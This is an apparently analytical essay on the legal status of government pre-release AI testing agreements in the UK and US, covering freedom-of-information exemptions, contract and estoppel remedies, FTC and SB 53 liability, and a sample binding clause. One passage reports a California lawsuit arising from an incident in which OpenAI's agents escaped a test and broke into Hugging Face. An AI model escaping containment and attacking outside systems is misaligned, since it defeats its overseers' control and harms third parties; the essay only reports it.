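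Section 41 exempts information that an authority obtained from someone else if releasing it would be a breach of confidence for which that person could sue. The Act's general public-interest test does not apply to section 41, but a court deciding whether there was a breach would consider the public interest anyway.

A signed agreement may fall outside section 41. In Derry City Council v Information Commissioner (2006), someone had asked for the terms on which Ryanair used the council's airport. The Information Tribunal held that the council had not "obtained" the terms from Ryanair, because the two sides had agreed them together, and it ordered disclosure. The same reasoning would largely apply to an access agreement that AISI had negotiated with a developer. It would not apply to a technical annex describing the developer's safeguards, because the developer supplied that information.

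Section 43 exempts trade secrets and information whose release would be likely to harm someone's commercial interests. The authority must still release the information unless the public interest in withholding it is stronger than the public interest in releasing it. A developer might persuade officials to withhold a planned release date that competitors could exploit. That argument would not cover a rule that AISI gets each model 14 days before release, because the rule does not reveal the date.

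AISI itself would probably worry that developers might stop volunteering their models if it published the terms. That isn't a commercial interest, so the government would have to rely on section 36, which protects the effective conduct of public affairs and carries the same public-interest test. The argument has some force because AISI depends on developers' goodwill, but the government has already published the disclaimers in three memoranda, and this has not stopped OpenAI from submitting models.

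Section 24 exempts information when withholding it is necessary to safeguard national security, again subject to the public-interest test. A minister can sign a certificate that counts as conclusive evidence of this need, and a requester can challenge the certificate only before a tribunal. Section 23 would exempt any part of an agreement that described the work of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, without a public-interest test.

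### Requests so far

An authority can also refuse a request because answering it would cost too much, whatever the documents contain. In September 2025 someone asked the Department for Culture, Media and Sport for all its current and former agreements with 14 named organisations, including two Anthropic companies and the data-analysis firm Palantir. The department refused the next month under section 12, which sets a limit of £600 for central government, or about three and a half days of one person's work. In its response, *FOI2025/08916* (2025), it said the request was too broad and suggested asking about two or three suppliers instead.

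The refusal does not show that the department had any agreement with Anthropic, or that it considered one secret. The department had not signed the 2025 memorandum and did not house AISI. A request to the right department for one named agreement would be much harder to refuse on cost, because officials may count time spent finding a document but not time spent deciding whether an exemption applies.

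In another request, *AISIC meeting minutes and agendas*, Feathers (2024) asked NIST in April 2024 for the agendas and minutes of its consortium and the consortium's working groups. NIST sent an interim response with documents attached, and MuckRock, a website where people file and publish such requests, lists the request as completed. Feathers did not ask for the members' agreements or the testing memoranda, so NIST did not have to decide whether to release them.

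UKTN's request about the OpenAI memorandum was more successful, because the technology department told it whether any trials had taken place. Requesters can sometimes learn how an agreement is working without seeing it, by asking how many models an institute received or how many reports it wrote. But since Narayan will not say which models AISI tests, the government might respond to a request about a particular model by refusing to confirm or deny that it holds the information.

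### What the missing texts would settle

Without the text of CAISI's agreements, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer may withhold a model from testing, or who chooses the version that CAISI tests. If the developer chooses, it might submit an early version and then release a more capable one. A customer who read that CAISI had tested the product would not know that the tested version was different.

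Legislators who want to make testing compulsory have a similar problem, because they need to know what the voluntary agreements already guarantee. A new law might add little for the companies that have signed if the agreements guarantee access to every frontier model, but if they guarantee nothing, the programme depends on each developer's willingness to continue. Smaller developers also cannot find out whether CAISI would offer them the same terms as Google.

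The most important unknown about the framework is what a developer gives up by joining. It might give up the freedom to release its model during the review or to choose its own trusted partners. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, which also asked the White House for the text, told CBS News that the public has a right to know "the government's interpretation of the law" on these issues.

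Publication would leave some questions open. Google DeepMind's published memorandum, for example, makes a vague promise of "priority technical access". A full text may also refer to annexes that stay private, and in the United States a reader would still need to know whether the official who signed the agreement had authority to do so.

### Terms that could be published

Most of the terms that determine an agreement's legal effect contain no trade secrets. An institute could publish:

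- the parties, the date, and the name and authority of each signatory;
- whether the agreement is binding, in whole or in part;
- which models it covers, by general description;
- how long before release access is due, and what kind of access;
- which other public bodies may see the results;
- who may publish findings, and whether the developer can object;
- how long the agreement lasts and how either side can leave.

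The names of unreleased models, login arrangements, safeguard designs, test questions and classified thresholds could go in a separate annex. The institute could update the annex for each model without renegotiating the rest of the agreement. Lawyers often divide commercial contracts this way.

There is good evidence that an agreement's terms can be separated from information about a company's technology. NIST published the consortium's template without exposing any member's technology. The judgment in the Spectrum Sciences case describes the confidentiality terms of a military CRADA in detail, and those terms reveal nothing about how the company's bomb-assembly conveyor worked.

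Developers and officials could still object to publishing some items on the list. A company with favourable terms would not want its rivals to ask for the same, and a hostile government might want to know how little time testers have with a model. The security objection might justify withholding the exact number of days, but not a clause on whether the agreement is binding. The commercial objection is weaker, because an institute that treats developers equally has little reason to hide what it offers them. The institute could publish a standard agreement and disclose when a particular developer had negotiated changes, without revealing the changes themselves.

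## What could be done if a party broke its word

Suppose a developer has promised an institute 14 days of access to each new frontier model, but releases one without providing it. Or suppose a researcher at the institute leaks documents explaining how a developer's safeguards work, and they appear on a public website. In either case, the wronged party can sue for breach if the two have a contract, but needs some other legal ground if they have only a memorandum.

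### Damages for the skipped test

Damages for breach of contract aim to put the claimant in the financial position it would have been in if the other side had kept its promise. For a skipped test, the sum is likely to be very small, because the institute would have gained test results, which it does not sell. It could claim money wasted on preparations, such as a contractor hired for the two-week test, but would find it harder to claim the salaries of permanent staff. An English court that finds a breach but no loss awards nominal damages of a few pounds.

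The government would suffer a real loss if a criminal later used the untested model to attack a public hospital's network. But it would have to prove that two weeks of testing would have revealed the weakness and that the developer would then have fixed it. The developer could also object that it had promised access to a model, not protection against hackers.

Courts have occasionally given a government the profits from a broken promise. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for the review he had agreed to. The government did not claim that the book contained classified information, but the Supreme Court awarded it his profits in Snepp v United States (1980). In Attorney General v Blake (2000), the House of Lords let the British government claim the unpaid royalties of an intelligence officer who had spied for the Soviet Union and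 later published his memoirs.

Like the developer, Snepp broke a promise to let officials review something before it became public. But Snepp and Blake had both held positions of special trust in secret services, unlike a company negotiating at arm's length, and the Lords said that awards of profits should be exceptional. Even if a court did make one, it might cover only the extra profit from releasing the model two weeks early.

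### Whether a court would delay a release

Where money is an inadequate remedy, a court can order a party to do what it promised (specific performance) or forbid it to do something (an injunction). In Co-operative Insurance v Argyll Stores (1997), the House of Lords refused to make a supermarket chain keep a loss-making shop open, partly because judges might have had to supervise the business for years. An order to open an account for testers is much simpler. But an order made after the release could not give the institute what it had bargained for, which was time with the model before anyone else had it.

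The institute would therefore have to ask for an injunction before the release. The original clause does not require the developer to announce a release date, so the institute might hear of the release too late. If it found out in time, an English judge would ask whether it had a serious case, whether damages would be adequate, and which side would suffer more from a wrong decision. The weakness of the claim for damages would help the institute on the second question, because it shows that money cannot replace the test.

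To obtain a temporary injunction, the Crown would normally have to promise to compensate the developer if the Crown then lost at trial. The developer's losses from a delayed launch could be large compared with AISI's budget. An English injunction would also be hard to enforce against a company with its staff and servers in California.

In the United States, the Justice Department could sue in a federal district court, which can hear any civil case the government brings. To get a preliminary injunction, it would have to show that it was likely to win and likely to suffer irreparable harm, and that the balance of hardship and the public interest favoured an order. Unlike a private claimant, it would not have to provide security for the developer's losses.

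A court could plausibly delay a release by 14 days if the contract clearly forbade an earlier one and the institute was ready to start testing. A longer delay is much less likely, even if the test went badly, because the institute would be asking for more than the developer had promised.

### Remedies for the leak

The developer could prove a loss from the leak more easily than the institute could from the skipped test, since it might have to rebuild its safeguards, postpone a product or compensate customers. In England, the developer could also ask for the fee that a reasonable company would have charged to release the institute from its duty of secrecy. In One Step v Morris-Garner (2018), the UK Supreme Court restricted such awards but accepted that they can be suitable for breach of a confidentiality agreement. The calculation would be artificial for safeguard documents, because no sensible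 developer would sell permission to publish them.

A developer suing in England for breach of contract or confidence could not get an injunction against AISI. Section 21 of the Crown Proceedings Act 1947 prevents courts from granting one against the Crown in ordinary civil cases, so a judge could only declare the developer's rights. The developer could get an injunction against a newspaper or website that had received the documents, but only while their contents were still confidential. In the Spycatcher case, about a former MI5 officer's memoirs, the House of Lords refused in 1988 to keep restraining British newspapers because the book was already on sale abroad.

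In the United States, the developer would take its contract claim to the Court of Federal Claims, as Spectrum Sciences did. The Tucker Act (28 U.S.C. § 1491) lets that court hear claims based on "any express or implied contract with the United States". District courts can also hear these claims, but only up to $10,000.

The court has little power to order officials to act. Alongside a money judgment, it can restore someone to a government post or have a record corrected, and it can send a matter back to an agency with directions. It can grant injunctions in disputes over how the government awards procurement contracts, but a testing agreement is unlikely to be a procurement contract. It could therefore make the government pay for the leak but probably could not order CAISI to recover the documents or retrain its staff.

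If more documents were at risk, the developer would do better to rely on the Trade Secrets Act in a district court than on the contract. In Megapulse v Lewis (1982), an electronics company tried to stop the Coast Guard from releasing technical data that it claimed as its own. The appeal court held that a district court could hear the case because the claim did not depend on the company's contracts with the government.

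A developer without a contract could also sue for compensation under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which makes the government liable for some wrongs by its employees. In Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals v Food and Drug Administration (2005), a drug company alleged that the agency had posted the company's manufacturing secrets online, and the appeals court allowed the claim to proceed. The government is liable only if the employee was acting within the scope of the job, so it might not be liable for a researcher who leaked documents out of spite.

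### Promissory estoppel

Promissory estoppel can hold someone to a promise that is not a contract. American courts generally require that the person making the promise should have expected the other side to rely on it, that the other side did rely on it, and that only enforcement can avoid injustice. An institute that hired contractors because a developer had emailed a firm testing date might meet all three requirements, though a court could limit the award to what the institute had spent. If the document said it was not legally binding, the developer could argue that nobody should have relied on it.

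The English doctrine of promissory estoppel would not help AISI sue a developer for breaking a promise, because it is mainly a defence. In Combe v Combe (1951), a divorced woman could not use it to claim the £100 a year that her former husband had promised her. A developer could use it, however, if AISI had agreed to skip testing one model and then sued over the missing test.

Estoppel is much weaker against the US government. Charles Richmond, a retired Navy welder with a disability pension, asked Navy staff how much he could earn as a school bus driver without losing the pension. They told him the wrong rule and gave him an out-of-date form. He took extra work, exceeded the limit, and lost six months of payments worth $3,993. The US Supreme Court ruled against him in *OPM v. Richmond* (1990) because the Constitution allows the Treasury to pay out money only where Congress has authorised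 it. Otherwise, officials could commit public funds by making mistaken promises.

The U.S. Supreme Court did not decide whether estoppel could ever succeed against the government, but noted that it had reversed every ruling it had reviewed that allowed it. Suppose a CAISI official with no authority to make contracts assured a developer that the government would pay for any leak. The developer could point out that a statute specifically denied Richmond his money, whereas no statute forbids compensation for a leak. This argument would probably fail, because the Constitution allows the government to pay only if a statute authorizes it. The Court of Federal Claims has also generally refused to hear promissory estoppel claims, because the Tucker Act covers only real agreements.

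### Legitimate expectation

In British public law, a court can hold a public body to a promise that is not a contract if the promise is clear, unambiguous and without relevant qualification, and the body has no good enough reason to break it. In R v North and East Devon Health Authority, ex parte Coughlan (2001), the authority had promised a few severely disabled patients that they could stay in a particular home for life, and then decided to close it. The Court of Appeal held that the decision was an abuse of power.

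A developer could rely on this doctrine if AISI had assured it in writing that it would never publish safeguard details and then decided to publish them. A "not legally binding" label would not necessarily defeat the claim, because the doctrine applies to promises made outside contract. In a judicial review, where a judge examines whether a public body acted lawfully, the court can also grant an injunction against a minister. The developer would have to bring the claim promptly, and within three months at the latest.

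The doctrine is poorly suited to the leak, because a researcher who breaks the rules has not made an official decision that a court could set aside. Judicial review also rarely leads to compensation. It would not help with the skipped test, because a private developer is not a public body.

### What a developer tells its customers

A developer that makes a false public statement about government testing may be liable even if it never promised the government anything. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive acts in commerce. The Commission, which enforces the Act, considers a statement or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decisions.

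If the developer's website stated that "the US government tests every model before we release it", skipping one test would make the statement false. A business choosing software for sensitive work might well care about that testing, and the FTC can treat businesses as consumers. But breaking a promise in an unpublished memorandum would not mislead any customer, and a statement that the company "works with" CAISI might remain true even if the company skipped several tests.

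Neither an institute nor a customer can sue under section 5. The FTC can usually fine a company only for breaking an earlier order or a specific rule, so a first deceptive statement typically leads to an order rather than a fine. Penalties for breaking an order can be very large. Facebook, which accepted an order about its privacy promises in 2012, agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating that order. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover for misleading consumers, without going to court first.

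On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over alleged unfair or deceptive acts, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). In October it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safeguards and security incidents, and for some marketing materials, as Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reported. The request for marketing materials suggests that the agency may compare the companies' safety claims with what they did. The FTC is not known to be examining any claim about government testing, and when it confirmed the investigation it did not say whether it had found a violation.

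California has gone further by suing OpenAI over what it said about its own tests. On 16 November the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while failing to follow its own policies. The case arose from the July attack in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

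The complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law and nuisance law. Bonta wants a judge to change how OpenAI operates and make it give up profits. If he wins, developers will have a strong reason to describe any test carefully, including a government one. But his claims are still allegations, and the nuisance claim depends more on dangerous conduct than on statements.

### What a developer tells its investors

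Investors can sue under Rule 10b-5, the main American rule on securities fraud, if a company deliberately or recklessly misstated an important fact. They must also show that they relied on the statement when they traded and lost money because of it. If the false statement was in the registration documents for a public share offering, buyers do not have to prove that the company meant to mislead them.

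This matters more as AI companies prepare to sell shares to the public. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Such a warning would not protect a developer that had also falsely written that AISI tested all its models before release.

Investors would probably lose a suit over the skipped test. A developer that said nothing would be liable under Rule 10b-5 only if its silence made something else it had said misleading, as the Supreme Court held in Macquarie Infrastructure v Moab Partners (2024). News of a missed test might also barely move the share price. Investors would have a better case if the company had cited government testing as a reason to trust the model and the model later caused a disaster.

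### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) can make a developer's own published safety plan enforceable. Its strictest requirements apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks, including how it uses third parties to assess them, and must comply with that framework.

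If a developer's framework stated that CAISI would get every new model for testing 14 days before release, skipping the test would be a violation, even if the developer had no contract with CAISI. A framework that said only that the developer "may consult" outside evaluators would not create this duty.

When it releases a new model, the company must also publish a report stating how far third-party evaluators were involved. The law does not define "third-party evaluators", but the term presumably covers a government institute. SB 53 also prohibits false statements about how a developer manages risk, which would include reporting a test that never happened. The developer has a defence if its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

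The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Earlier versions of the bill set the limit at $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. A $1 million penalty is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in just over $500 million, and a far smaller share for the leading developers.

A developer can also rewrite its framework, but it must publish any material change within 30 days and justify it, so removing a promise of government testing would at least be visible. The act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so a developer might be able to leave a test out of its report if its testing contract with CAISI forbade it to reveal that the test had taken place.

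SB 53 regulates developers, so it does not help with the leak. It also does not require a company to include government testing in its framework. The penalty applies only to companies that do, so a cautious lawyer might advise a developer to leave government testing out.

### A clause that a court could enforce

A binding British version of the 14-day clause might read as follows, with invented figures:

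1. Example AI Ltd (the Developer) and the Minister for the Cabinet Office, acting for the Crown through AISI (the Institute), intend this agreement to be legally binding for two years. English law governs it and the English courts will decide any dispute.
2. It covers every new model that the Developer or its parent company trains with more than 10^26 operations, including later training. "Release" means giving anyone outside the corporate group access to the model, except to evaluate it.
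3. The Developer will give the Institute 30 days' notice of each release. For 14 full days before release, it will provide the final version of the model, both with its safeguards and with them switched off, through accounts that can each handle 100,000 requests a day. A day on which either account fails does not count.
4. The Developer will not release the model, or let its parent release it, until those 14 days have passed. If a law or a compulsory government order prevents it from giving access, this restriction does not apply.
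5. If the Developer releases the model early, it will pay £250,000 for each missing day. The Institute may also ask a court to stop the release.
6. The Institute will keep the model and its safeguards secret and deliver a written report by the tenth day. It cannot delay the release beyond the 14 days. If it breaches its duty of secrecy, the Crown will pay the Developer's proven losses up to £50 million.

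The definition of release covers a launch to a restricted group, which is how Anthropic first released Mythos 5.1. Under paragraph 4, an export ban would excuse the developer, but an informal request from the White House would not. If the parent company controls the launch, it should sign too, because otherwise the institute might be able to sue only a subsidiary with few assets.

The fixed payment means AISI would not have to prove a financial loss. In ParkingEye v Beavis (2015), the UK Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge on a motorist who had overstayed in a free car park, although the company had not directly lost any money. The company had a legitimate interest in keeping spaces available, and the charge was not out of proportion to that interest. AISI has a legitimate interest in testing models before criminals can use them, but it would need to explain why £250,000 a day was proportionate.

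An American version would need different terms. The director of NIST could sign it as a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), which would settle the question of authority. The daily payment should be based on an estimate of what a missed test would cost, such as the expense of emergency testing after release. In Priebe & Sons v United States (1947), the Supreme Court refused to let the government collect a fixed sum from an egg supplier whose late inspections had not delayed any delivery. Federal agencies generally cannot promise open-ended compensation, so unless Congress had funded a specific promise, the developer would rely on ordinary damages for a leak.

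The developer mainly gives up control over its timetable. It must have the final version ready two weeks early, so a late change could restart the 14 days, and a competitor might launch in the meantime. A missed test would cost it £3.5 million. A large developer might willingly pay that to launch first, so the possibility of an injunction matters more than the payment. In return, the developer gets a report in time to fix some flaws, an enforceable promise of secrecy and certainty about when it can release the model.

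The institute would have to keep enough staff and computing capacity to test a model on 30 days' notice, even if three developers chose the same fortnight. Its liability for leaks could also approach its entire annual budget, so the Treasury would probably have to approve the agreement. Developers might supply only what the contract required, without the extra material that some now share voluntarily. No court could order developers to sign, and some might refuse.
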